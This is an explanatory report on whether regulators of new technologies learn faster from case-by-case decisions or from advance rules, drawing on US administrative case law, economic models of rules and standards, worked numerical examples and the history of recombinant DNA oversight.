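# Case-by-case decisions or advance rules: which teaches regulators faster about a new technology

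## What case-by-case decisions and advance rules are, and what counts as learning

A regulator that hears of a harm nobody had anticipated can investigate the firm concerned and decide what that firm must do, or it can write a rule for every firm in the business. Lawyers have argued over this choice since at least the 1940s, mainly in terms of fairness and how much power an agency should have. When a technology is new and few people understand its dangers, the choice also affects how soon anyone learns what goes wrong and what helps. Regulators have faced it with gene technology, the early internet, drones and autonomous vehicles, and they now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

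An early American example comes from finance. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, the company's managers bought its preferred stock. Under the plan then before the Commission, those purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The managers had hidden nothing and committed no fraud, and no rule forbade what they did. The Commission still refused to let their shares convert into the new stock, though it could have let them keep their gain and banned such purchases only in future reorganisations. The managers went to court.

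The SEC issued a case-by-case decision, which is a ruling on one actor's conduct or request. Such a ruling can affect others besides its parties if it becomes a precedent, an earlier decision that later decision-makers either follow or must distinguish from their own case. If the SEC had written a ban instead, that would have been an advance rule, which is a general requirement that is fixed before the conduct it governs and binds everyone in a class.

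Some case-by-case decisions come after the conduct. These are enforcement cases: investigations, recalls, settlements, orders, lawsuits. Others come before it. In a permission case a firm asks for a permit, licence, exemption or waiver, and the regulator answers that firm alone. Phillips (2021), in *A Change of Policy*, describes adjudication, the lawyers' word for deciding cases, as retrospective, which fits enforcement and leaves permission out. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how US federal agencies must act, is wider. Under it licensing counts as adjudication, and a licence includes any approval, exemption or "other form of permission". So a waiver for one drone operator and a penalty against one carmaker belong to the same legal category, though a regulator is likely to learn different things from them. The operator brings evidence because it wants a yes. The carmaker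 may have good reason to volunteer as little as it can. (The Federal Water ruling had something of both: the managers needed approval for their new shares, but they had already bought the old ones.)

Advance rules can also be divided into those that govern conduct and those that require information. A rule that a car's brakes must stop it within a set distance governs conduct, and it can be only as good as what its drafters knew when they chose the distance. A rule that every carmaker must report brake failures within ten days is a reporting duty, which is an advance rule that requires actors to send information and leaves their conduct otherwise free. A regulator can write a reporting duty before it knows why brakes fail. But it has to specify what firms must report, and a harm that falls outside the wording can go unreported for years.

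### Precision and procedure

The word "rule" is ambiguous here because lawyers use it in two distinctions. The first is about precision: a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, a broad legal test whose content officials settle when they apply it. The second is about procedure. An agency makes general law by rulemaking and decides particular matters by adjudication.

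Either procedure can produce either kind of law. Phillips uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in the park. An agency enforcing the ban could decide only whether one object is a vehicle, or it could use the case to announce a test with several factors for all later objects, much as it could in a regulation. In 1966 the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections in the United States, used a case called *Excelsior Underwear* to announce that employers must hand over the names and addresses of everyone eligible to vote, a rule about as exact as a regulation could be. Congress, by contrast, banned "unfair labor practices" in advance and for everybody, but left the Board to work out what the ban meant.

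Many arguments for and against case-by-case decisions and advance rules are actually about how precise the law is. Someone who praises case-by-case regulation for its flexibility may only be praising vague law, which an agency could also write in advance.

### What US law allows

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Federal Water managers' argument that the SEC could act against purchases like theirs only by a general rule for the future. The majority wrote that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute by general rule "as much as possible", but must also be free to proceed by individual order. An agency may meet a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, or have too little experience with a problem to justify "rigidifying its tentative judgment into a hard and fast rule". A problem may also vary too much from case to case for a general rule to cover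 it.

The first two of those situations fit a new technology fairly well. But the Court was explaining what an agency may do while it knows little, and did not claim that deciding cases would teach it more.

The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to that claim in 1974, in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace*. The Labor Board had to decide whether a company's buyers, the staff who purchase its supplies, counted as managers and so fell outside the labour statute. A lower court had said that the Board could change its position on buyers only through rulemaking. The Supreme Court disagreed. American firms employed hundreds of thousands of buyers with widely differing duties, and the justices doubted that a general test would be of much use. They granted that rulemaking would let the Board hear from industry and labour, but said that a case "may also produce the relevant information necessary to mature and fair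 consideration", since the buyers and the company would get a full hearing.

As a claim about knowledge, this has little support. One company's buyers can describe their own jobs in detail but can say almost nothing about buyers' jobs at other companies. The Court deferred to the Board's choice of method and offered no evidence of what the Board had learned from earlier cases.

Scholars have attacked agencies' freedom to choose between rulemaking and case-by-case decisions for different reasons. Mayton, in *The Legislative Resolution of the Rulemaking Versus Adjudication Problem in Agency Lawmaking* (1980), argued that Congress had meant rulemaking to be the only way to make new general law, partly because agencies learn from it. Lawson and Postell, in *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine* (2023), object on constitutional grounds to agencies creating new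 duties while deciding a case. They also point out that only four justices signed the 1947 opinion on which the doctrine rests.

The newest limit came from a federal appeals court in *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB*, decided on 6 March 2026. Two of three Sixth Circuit judges held that a standard made in a case must arise from that case's facts and help resolve it. The Labor Board had used a 2023 dispute with the building-materials company Cemex to announce a new test for when an employer must bargain with a union that lost its election. But the Board had already settled the Cemex dispute under its old test, and it justified the new one by decades of experience with other cases. The majority therefore considered the new test a rule presented as a case decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* (2026), no appeals court appears to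 have rejected a Labor Board precedent on such grounds in nearly 60 years.

The ruling matters for learning because, under its reasoning, an agency that notices a pattern only after hundreds of cases may have to go through rulemaking before it can act on the pattern in general terms. The law is unsettled. Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex* reports that on 11 May 2026 the Board asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to review a different appeals court's decision upholding the order against Cemex itself. That refusal reveals little about the *Brown-Forman* test, since the Board had also justified the Cemex order under the old test.

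### Who brings the information

In a case, the information comes from what the parties offer and what the agency can force them to produce, which can be a great deal. When an employer refused to supply the list of names that *Excelsior* had called for, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969) that the list was "evidence", so the Board could demand it by subpoena. But because one party's interests are at stake, the officials deciding a formal case may not discuss it privately with outsiders, and Mayton notes that the procedure limits their use of outside experts and studies.

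Rulemaking usually follows a procedure called notice and comment, in which anyone interested can respond to a proposal. The agency first publishes the proposed rule, or a description of the issues, in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. People then submit what the Act calls "written data, views, or arguments". After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, generally at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. The Act lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds good cause to think them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

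The drafters of the Act expected agencies to learn this way. Mayton quotes a Senate report's statement that an agency's knowledge "is rarely complete". Justice William Douglas wrote in his *Wyman-Gordon* dissent that agencies "learn from the suggestions of outsiders", in a passage reprinted by the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank.

Commenting on a proposed rule is voluntary, however, so a firm that holds the only records of a failure can file a long comment and leave the failure out. Phillips adds that firms can flood the record with biased material, and that courts have pushed agencies to answer every issue a later lawsuit might raise, which slows them down. Phillips also points out that an agency deciding a case can let third parties intervene or file briefs, and can advertise for public input in the *Federal Register*. The range of information an agency gets therefore depends on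 how it runs the procedure as well as on which procedure it picks.

### Five questions and their clocks

A regulator can be busy for years without learning much, so this report assesses learning one failure mode at a time. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, with its own cause and remedy. We ask five questions about each one.

| Question | What earns a yes | When the clock stops |
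| --- | --- | --- |
| Did anyone find an unknown failure? | Someone describes a failure mode that regulators had not listed | A firm, regulator or outsider recognises it |
| Did anyone measure its frequency? | A count of events, set against exposure such as miles driven or hours flown | The first usable rate exists |
| Did anyone establish its cause? | Evidence supports an explanation of when the failure will recur | Investigators reach that finding |
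| Did anyone test a remedy? | Someone compares outcomes with and without the remedy, or before and after it | The comparison yields a result |
| Did others learn of it? | Other firms and regulators get enough detail to act | The detail reaches them |

The clock for finding a failure starts at its first known occurrence, and the other four clocks start on the day of discovery. A firm that finds a fault and keeps quiet stops the first clock but leaves the last one running, sometimes for years. The first clock's start date is often an estimate, because nobody recognises the first occurrence until later.

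Cases mislead most easily about how often a harm occurs. Ten lawsuits over a product show that it caused harm at least ten times, if the claims are true. They don't show the rate of harm, because only some harms are noticed, traced to a product, brought to a regulator and decided in public. This is called case selection, and it can change while the underlying danger stays the same, for instance when newspapers start covering the harm.

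Establishing why a product failed takes more than an allegation, and often more than a settlement. A firm that settles within three months gives the regulator a quick result, but if it admits nothing and the investigators close the file, nobody may ever find out the cause.

Testing a remedy is the step regulators most easily assume they have taken. In 1962 the Labor Board decided, in the *Fibreboard* case, that an employer planning to subcontract its union members' work must first bargain with the union over the decision. The Board said experience had shown that candid discussion often solved such problems. Mayton recounts that the law professor Merton Bernstein sent a questionnaire to labour and management for an article published in 1970. The typical reply was that the parties went through a pretence of bargaining that cost more in legal fees and changed nothing. Bernstein concluded that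 "an enormous number of Board doctrines are based upon untested suppositions". His questionnaire was a weak test of the remedy, because it collected opinions and employers had an obvious motive to call the duty useless. But it was still a test, and it came eight years after the Board had imposed the duty. An advance rule can rest on untested suppositions just as easily. Notice and comment brings in predictions of what a rule will do, but someone still has to check them against the rule's actual effects.

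### Mixed regimes

Few regulatory regimes use only cases or only rules. A permission case usually depends on an advance rule, since a firm needs an exemption only when a general requirement blocks what it wants to do. Reporting requirements give agencies leads for enforcement cases. Rules can also settle questions that arise within cases. Phillips describes a statute that told the Labor Board to determine the proper bargaining unit "in each case", and a Supreme Court decision that still let the Board do so by regulation. Sometimes an agency cannot choose between cases and rules. Lawson and Postell give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which can set pollution standards only by rule.

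Regimes also change over time. By Phillips's account, most US agencies worked mostly through cases until the 1960s, then turned to rulemaking, which became very slow as courts, presidents and Congress added requirements. The Labor Board kept to cases almost throughout. A few regulators use what scholars call planned adaptation, designing a rule to be revised and setting up a programme to gather the evidence for revising it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents may fire the members of independent agencies at will, and the experts in Law360's *Volatility May Follow As Justices Make Agency Firings Easier* expect this to make enforcement priorities change faster. A regulator that learns by accumulating cases is vulnerable to such changes, because new leaders can drop a line of investigations halfway through.

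When agencies mix these instruments, it is hard to tell which one led to a discovery. Suppose a mandatory crash report reveals a software fault, an investigation traces the cause, and a recall forces a repair. Neither enforcement nor advance rules should get credit for the whole episode, because a reporting rule revealed the fault and investigators found its cause. Each finding has to be credited to the instrument that produced it, even when one agency used all of them in the same year.

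## The theory of which mode learns faster, 1965 to 2025

By 1980 most American administrative lawyers thought rules were the better way to make policy. Mayton reports this consensus and cites articles supporting it, including David Shapiro's *The Choice of Rulemaking or Adjudication in the Development of Administrative Policy* (1965). On this view, rulemaking produces a published text that applies to everyone alike, and does so more quickly. J. Skelly Wright, a federal judge, wrote in 1974 that disputes over energy and the environment were too urgent for "the ponderous workings of adjudication".

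The argument that rulemaking is faster weakened over time. Antonin Scalia, in *Making Law Without Making Rules* (1981), pointed out that the White House now required regulatory analysis and budget-office clearance for new rules, and that some rules also went to Congress for a possible veto. Agencies deciding cases faced nothing comparable. Forty years later, Phillips listed speed among the advantages of deciding cases.

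An agency can make policy quickly without learning anything. The consensus also relied on the claim that public comment educates the agency. Lee's *Beyond APA Section 553* (2023) explains why this can be only partly true, using two problems taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The first is that knowledge is scattered among many people, and comments can gather some of it. The second is that some knowledge, such as how firms will respond to the rule itself, does not exist yet when the agency writes the rule, so consultation cannot produce it. Much of what a regulator needs to know about a new technology is of this second kind.

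### Paying for information once or in every case

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treated the choice as a question of cost. He distinguished how detailed a law is from when officials decide its content, and used "rule" and "standard" only for the timing. In an example from his *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Kaplow's rule is therefore close to an advance rule, while his standard gets its meaning from case-by-case decisions.

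Under either a rule or a standard, somebody has to find out which substances are dangerous. A government that writes a rule pays for that research once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, each firm has to do its own research or guess, and the court has to work out the answer again in every dispute. A rule therefore costs more to make than a standard but less to use.

Suppose, using invented figures, that researching a rule costs 100, applying it costs nothing, and deciding each case under a standard costs 5. The rule and the standard then cost the same after 20 cases, which would take five years for an agency that expects four cases a year. If applying the rule costs 1 per case, it saves only 4 per case and breaks even after 25. This is why Kaplow's analysis favours rules for conduct that recurs often in much the same form, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

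Precedent complicates this calculation because it can turn a standard into a rule. If the first court to hear a case about a solvent investigates it thoroughly, and later courts follow that decision, everyone who uses the solvent afterwards knows the law in advance. Companies came to treat the Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements as guidance in much the same way. Kaplow adds that a recent government report on toxicity works almost like a rule if everyone knows that courts will rely on it. For a regulator that decides case by case, then, a lot depends on whether it publishes its findings.

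The comparison also changes if information gets cheaper with time. Suppose the research costs 100 today but would cost 40 after ten cases, because by then firms have kept records and researchers know what to measure. Deciding the ten cases costs 50, so waiting costs 90 in total, compared with 100 for writing the rule now. If the research still cost 100 after ten cases, waiting would cost 150. In general, waiting for *k* cases saves money only if it makes the research cheaper by more than 5*k*.

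That calculation leaves out the people who get hurt while the agency waits. If each of the ten cases involves damage worth 2 that the early rule would have prevented, the total loss from waiting is 110 and the agency should have written the rule. Writers on AI policy use the term "evidence dilemma" for this tension between acting on thin evidence and waiting for harm.

A more basic limit of Kaplow's framework for new technologies is that it treats information as something a government can buy. This is reasonable for solvents, because toxicologists know how to test them, but nobody can commission a study of a failure that nobody has thought of. A regulator needs some way to discover failures it didn't anticipate, and the models that came after Kaplow differ mainly in where those discoveries come from.

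### Courts that investigate and courts that rely on precedent

Lawyers had long believed that cases could supply the knowledge for rules. *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (Johnston 1991) retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's classic account of how this happens. In his account, judges at first let juries decide whether a defendant had been careless. The judges learned from the verdicts which precautions made sense in which circumstances, then turned these lessons into rules by directing juries which verdict to reach.

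In *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, Baker and Mezzetti (2010) built a mathematical model of a court that learns in roughly this way. They arrange activities, such as degrees of driver inattention, on a line from 0 to 1 by how risky they are. Activities beyond some threshold on the line do more harm than good, but the court does not know where the threshold is. It does know that the threshold lies between the riskiest activity it has investigated and allowed and the least risky one it has investigated and forbidden.

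When a new case arrives, the court can investigate it fully, at a cost *C*, and learn for certain whether the activity is acceptable. It can instead decide by analogy with earlier cases, which costs nothing but risks an error that costs society *L*.

In a made-up example, the court has allowed an activity at 0.3 and forbidden one at 0.8, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in between. If the court allows an activity at 0.35 by analogy with the one at 0.3, it has a 10% chance of error, because it errs only if the threshold lies between the two. For a case at 0.55, deciding by analogy has a 50% chance of error. If investigating costs 20 and an error costs 100, a court that cares only about the present case should investigate when the chance of error is above 20%, which means any case between 0.4 and 0.7. A court that also cares about later judges should investigate a somewhat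 wider range, because each investigation helps them too. Investigating the case at 0.55, for example, halves the range in which the threshold might lie.

In this model a court may also sensibly stop learning. Suppose an investigation costs 60, while the court expects to lose only 50 by deciding even the most uncertain case without one. Investigating is then worthwhile only if it helps with later cases. As the uncertain range shrinks, fewer later cases fall inside it, and eventually the court stops investigating before it has found the threshold. Baker and Mezzetti prove more generally that when investigations are expensive relative to errors, the law settles into a mixture of right and wrong answers, even though every judge wants the right ones. They also show that a court that learns will sometimes treat identical cases differently, allowing an activity by analogy one year and forbidding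 it the next, after an investigation.

This result depends heavily on arranging activities on a line, which lets one decision at 0.55 settle everything riskier than 0.55. For a regulator facing a new technology, failure modes usually have no such order. Investigators who learn that a drone's battery fails in the cold have learned nothing about what the drone does when it loses its radio link. Each failure mode then needs its own investigation, and precedent saves much less work. Baker and Mezzetti also assume that investigations always find the truth, though they argue that occasional mistakes would cancel out over time. They assume too that cases reach the court at random, which is the hardest assumption to accept.

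### What firms reveal before and after they act

A regulator can also learn by watching firms, without waiting for anyone to complain. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses bank capital requirements as an example. More capital makes the banking system safer, but each bank knows its own cost of raising it and the regulator does not. The regulator has to set one requirement for all banks.

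Suppose, again with invented figures, that society gains 10 for each bank that raises the capital, and that raising it costs some banks 4 and others 14. A general requirement is then worthwhile only if more than 40% of banks have low costs. A regulator that guesses half of them do will impose the requirement. If the true share is 20%, the average cost is 12, and society loses an average of 2 per bank.

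The regulator could instead announce that banks must take "due care" and see what they do. A low-cost bank has reason to raise its capital early, since catching up later costs more, while a high-cost bank is more likely to wait. If only a fifth of banks raise capital early, the regulator can infer that costs are mostly high and drop the plan. However, banks that guess wrong will either have spent money for nothing or have to make expensive changes. The regulator can also be misled, because a single large bank may hold back even though its costs are low, knowing that the regulator will not want to order a costly correction. Kotowski and colleagues find that watching firms' responses works best when there are many small firms, adjustment is cheap and the regulator knows little to begin with.

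A new technology easily meets the last of those conditions but often fails the first. The model also applies less well to safety, because banks know their costs and reveal them through their behaviour, whereas a firm that doesn't know its product fails cannot reveal the failure through its behaviour. The "standard" in this model ends in one requirement for every bank, so Kotowski and colleagues are really comparing writing a general rule early with writing it late.

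Givati (2014), in *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law*, considers two procedures in which firms ask the agency before they act, which most of the earlier literature had ignored. Licensing requires every firm to ask, as drug makers must ask the US Food and Drug Administration. Advance ruling makes asking optional, as when a company asks the tax authorities how they will treat a planned restructuring. Givati argues that deciding after the fact creates two problems, and that agencies should therefore use both procedures more.

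He calls one of them holdup. A firm cannot easily move a plant once it is built, so an agency is tempted to regulate the technology inside strictly. Firms expect this and build elsewhere. The other is leniency. A city's buildings department will hesitate to condemn an apartment block where families already live, and builders who know this will build first and argue with the department later.

Holdup and leniency both slow learning. Because of holdup, regulators never see some technologies. Under leniency, an official who is reluctant to ban a technology already in place has little reason to investigate its risks closely. Licensing avoids this second problem by requiring evidence while a refusal still does little damage, but the evidence can cover only what testing shows before the public uses the product. Regulators learn less from advance rulings, because a firm with worrying test results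 can choose not to request one.

Firms also learn about regulators. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (2021, revised November 2025), Almendares and Gilbert ask what firms conclude when the state does not enforce a law. Suppose a rule gives firms ten days to report an accident, one firm takes twelve, and nothing happens. Other firms can reasonably infer that the agency lacks the staff or the will to enforce the rule. If the law instead requires firms to report "promptly", the agency's inaction might mean only that it considered twelve days prompt. Almendares and Gilbert conclude that a weak agency may get more compliance from a vague law than from an exact one. The argument is theoretical, but it matters for reporting duties, which produce information only as long as firms believe somebody checks.

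### Which cases arrive

Economists studying judge-made law considered case selection from early on, and at first they counted it as an advantage. In a 1977 model by Paul Rubin, which Baker and Mezzetti summarise, people go to court over bad rules and settle disputes under good ones, because there is more to gain from overturning a bad rule. Courts therefore see mostly bad rules, so even judges who decided at random would strike down more bad rules than good ones, and the law would improve. Later writers have sharply contested this.

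Whatever its merits for contract or property law, the mechanism needs litigants who know what is hurting them, and people harmed by a new technology often don't. A product might fail in two ways. One failure injures 100 people a year in an obvious way, and 10% of them complain. The other harms 1,000 people a year, but so gradually that only one of them connects the harm to the product and complains. The regulator, who receives ten complaints about the first failure and one about the second, will naturally conclude that the first is ten times as common, when it is actually a tenth as common.

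Johnston points out that legal uncertainty changes people's behaviour, and so changes which disputes arise and reach a court. He therefore expects the law to swing endlessly between precise rules and open-ended balancing tests, rather than progress steadily as Holmes described. If complaints fall after a ruling, a regulator cannot tell from the number alone whether the harm has fallen or people no longer think it worthwhile to complain.

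Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that decision-makers would misread even a perfectly fair sample of cases. He thinks a judge who has to resolve one dispute will take its striking features to be typical of all the others that the new rule will govern. A real dispute is therefore more likely to distort the judge's view than to improve it, contrary to the traditional belief that judges make better law when real people and facts keep them honest. Holmes had complained that great cases make bad law, but he meant exceptional cases, and Schauer extends the complaint to ordinary ones. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) continued the argument in *The Trouble with Cases*, published in a book that compares regulation with litigation.

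Emily Sherwin's reply, *Judges as Rulemakers*, acknowledges these risks but finds Schauer's verdict on the common law too harsh, at least when judges work in the more traditional way. Rachlinski (2006) contrasts building law from the bottom up, one dispute at a time, with building it from the top down.

Schauer's objection is strong against a general requirement based on a single vivid event, but legislatures and agencies have also written many advance rules in response to one disaster. The objection is much weaker against an order that tells one firm to fix one fault, because that order doesn't depend on the fault being typical. It also doesn't apply to discovery, since one very unusual case is enough to prove that a failure mode exists, though not that the remedy that suited this firm would suit others.

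### Rules that can learn

Yair Listokin's *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008) challenged the earlier assumption that an agency writes a rule and then leaves it alone. It argued that policymakers should value policies with uncertain results, provided they can reverse them. In a simple example, policy A reliably yields 10 a year, while policy B is equally likely to yield 30 a year or lose 20 a year, for an average of 5. A is better for a one-off choice. But over ten years, an agency that tries B for a year and then keeps whichever policy is better can expect 5 in the first year and 20 in each of the other nine, for a total of 185, against 100 for A. If the agency cannot tell how B turned out and stays with it, it can expect only 5 a year, or 50 in all. The argument for experimenting also fails if the bad outcome cannot be undone.

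Reeve Bull's *Regulatory Trial and Error*, in The Regulatory Review, lists ways to get such comparisons. Bull was then research director of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. If a rule exempts firms with revenues below $100 million, an agency can compare firms just under the line with firms just over it. When it grants a firm a waiver, it can compare that firm with the regulated ones. It can also set a goal and let firms or states reach it in different ways. The most ambitious option is to assign firms to different rules at random, as in a medical trial, though this raises legal questions about treating similar firms unequally.

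The comparison using waivers is attractive because regulators could learn about a general rule from a single permission case. It is also the least reliable comparison, because firms that ask for waivers are seldom typical and there may be only two or three of them. Random assignment solves the problem of atypical firms, but when failures are rare, it takes an enormous number of uses to tell a real difference between the groups from chance.

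Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, propose making discovery one of the main purposes of regulation. They borrow an example from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which traffic lights start out badly timed but improve by resetting their timing each morning according to the previous day's traffic. Most regulators have less complete information than the lights, whose sensors can count every car.

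Planned adaptation is the most developed form of this idea and the one with a record to examine. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for it in US regulation, counting only programmes that had committed in advance to a review and gathered new evidence for it. They collected 32 initiatives that supposedly involved reviewing old rules, but excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the reviews had happened or because nothing of substance had changed. Some of the rest were "changing without learning", in which an agency altered rules without studying their effects. Others were "learning without changing". The federal highway safety agency, for instance, had published a series of studies of its own past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

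The five programmes that passed cover air pollution standards, aircraft safety certification, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale, nutrition requirements for people, and nutrition requirements for animals.

The air pollution programme is the fullest example. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standard for each of six pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside experts check the summary before officials consider changing the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The agency first regulated visible smoke. When studies linked the harm to smaller particles, it regulated those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. The reviews therefore changed both what the agency measured and how much of it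 was allowed.

This shows that regulators can learn under advance rules, but it is weak evidence that they learn quickly. The agency missed its five-year deadlines, started several reviews only after someone sued, and adjusted the particle standard three times in about thirty years. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle may suit the pace of the science. That may be right for soot, whose chemistry stays the same, but a longer cycle would poorly suit a product that its maker replaces every few months. No comparison shows what the agency would have learned without the scheduled reviews. People also already knew that smoke was harmful when the programme began, so it succeeded at refining knowledge of a known danger, which is easier than finding an unlisted one.

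### One failure, three ways of finding it

None of these models directly compares how soon cases, reporting duties and testing would reveal the same unknown failure, but an invented example can. If a product fails in a particular harmful way once in every 20,000 uses, and people use it a million times a month, it will fail that way 50 times a month.

With cases alone, if 2% of failures reach an authority and a fifth of those end in a public finding, the authority hears of one failure a month and the public learns of one every five months on average. A reporting duty under which firms report 60% of the failures it covers produces 30 reports a month if the definition of a reportable event includes this failure, and none if it doesn't. The last option is for the firm to run 10,000 trials before release. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%, so testers have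 about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

| Method | Chance of at least one sighting in the first month | Chance within a year | Failure rate that the count would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases: complaint reaches an authority | 63% | over 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cases: public finding, ignoring the length of proceedings | 18% | 91% | 1 in 5,000,000 |
| Reporting duty that covers the failure | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 in 33,000 |
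| Reporting duty that misses the failure | 0% | 0% | none |
| 10,000 trials before release | 39%, before any public use | 39% | 1 in 10,000 if testers see it once |

The true rate is 1 in 20,000. Public findings understate it by a factor of 250, while reports get within a factor of two.

Whether the duty works better than cases depends on how likely its drafters were to describe the failure in advance and on how long one is willing to wait. Over the first month, the duty is more likely than cases to bring the failure to public notice if the chance that its definition covers the failure is above 18%. Over a year, that chance would have to exceed 91%, because cases keep arriving regardless of the definition, and one of them will probably make the failure public. This is the best argument for cases as a means of discovery, but it depends on quick proceedings. If an investigation takes a year,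 cases produce no public finding in the first year.

It depends even more on the assumption that 2% of failures reach an authority. That figure might be right for failures that cause obvious injuries. If the harm is hard to trace and only 0.02% of failures reach an authority, a complaint arrives about once every eight years and a public finding about once every 42 years. A reporting duty is less affected by this, provided firms can detect the failure in their own records.

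How much trials can teach depends mainly on how rare the failure is. Testers would need about 60,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing this one, and 10,000 trials would have about a 1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million uses. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to recognise the failure when it happens. The great advantage of trials is that nobody outside the firm gets hurt. If the duty covers the failure, about two failures occur before the first report. With cases, about 250 occur before the first public finding, even if the proceedings take no time.

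A regulator could use all three. If the definition has an even chance of covering the failure, and the three methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it in the first year is 0.61 × 0.5 × 0.09, or just under 3%. The real chance is probably higher, because the methods are likely to miss some of the same failures. Whoever wrote the definition probably had the same failures in mind as whoever designed the trials, and if a harm doesn't seem to come from the product, its victims won't think to complain about the product either.

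## Gene technology, 1974 to 2026: strict rules loosened through reviewed exceptions

In 1972 biologists reported a way to move genes from one species into the cells of another. The technique, called recombinant DNA, let a researcher insert a short piece of DNA from a fly, a frog or a person into a bacterium, which copied the piece every time it divided. Nobody had seen the technique hurt anyone, but some of the biologists who used it worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. American officials therefore wrote strict rules before they had any cases to learn from, and loosened most of the rules over the following decades.

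### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a committee of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments and asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and concluded that most experiments could go ahead behind suitable barriers. Since nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, the participants matched the barriers to what the Congressional Research Service (1982) called "perceived hypothetical risk".

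The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its first meeting. NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976, and Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains how they worked. They banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. For the rest, they set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, required *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of a gut bacterium. The higher two required versions of K-12 that scientists had weakened further, for example by making them depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature.

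The Guidelines were an advance rule, but they bound only institutions that received federal research money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. From January 1980, NIH gave companies a way to comply voluntarily.

NIH first relaxed its rules on a large scale on 22 December 1978, when it lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some classes entirely. The main evidence came from expert meetings. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH also adopted, with a few changes, recommendations from a later meeting at Ascot in England. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the 1978 revision suggested moving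 the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

Experiments to measure the risk seem to have mattered less at this stage. Talbot credits them with supporting the changes "in part", but NIH did not propose a formal programme of risk experiments until April 1979, four months after the relaxation. In the best-known experiment, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. The results appeared in 1979, so they are better evidence for the later relaxations than for the first.

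The RAC's case-by-case decisions produced narrower knowledge. A researcher who wanted NIH to certify a crippled strain at one of the higher levels had to submit data on how well it survived, and the RAC had to approve the data. In such a permission case, the applicant produced evidence that every later user of the strain could rely on. Exceptions to the bans taught less, because the committee judged an experiment on paper before anyone had done it. In 1983, for example, NIH followed the RAC's advice and allowed Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. Opponents sued over NIH's failure to study the environmental effects properly, and the test did not take place until 1987, so the exception produced no measurement of the risk for four years.

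Ordinary use produced far more experience than either the exceptions or the risk experiments. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, a rate of harm above about 3/*n* is unlikely, so three million harmless clones would make a rate above one in a million unlikely. This holds only if somebody would have noticed the harm, and a laboratory worker with a stomach infection might not have suspected the bacteria they worked with. Still, an epidemic of the kind people feared in 1974 would have been hard to miss.

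NIH took thirty months to revise the Guidelines for the first time. It published two drafts, sent the second to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. But the 1978 Guidelines included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a revision, which NIH published at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. NIH then amended the Guidelines about every three months. This was planned adaptation at a much faster pace than the air pollution reviews.

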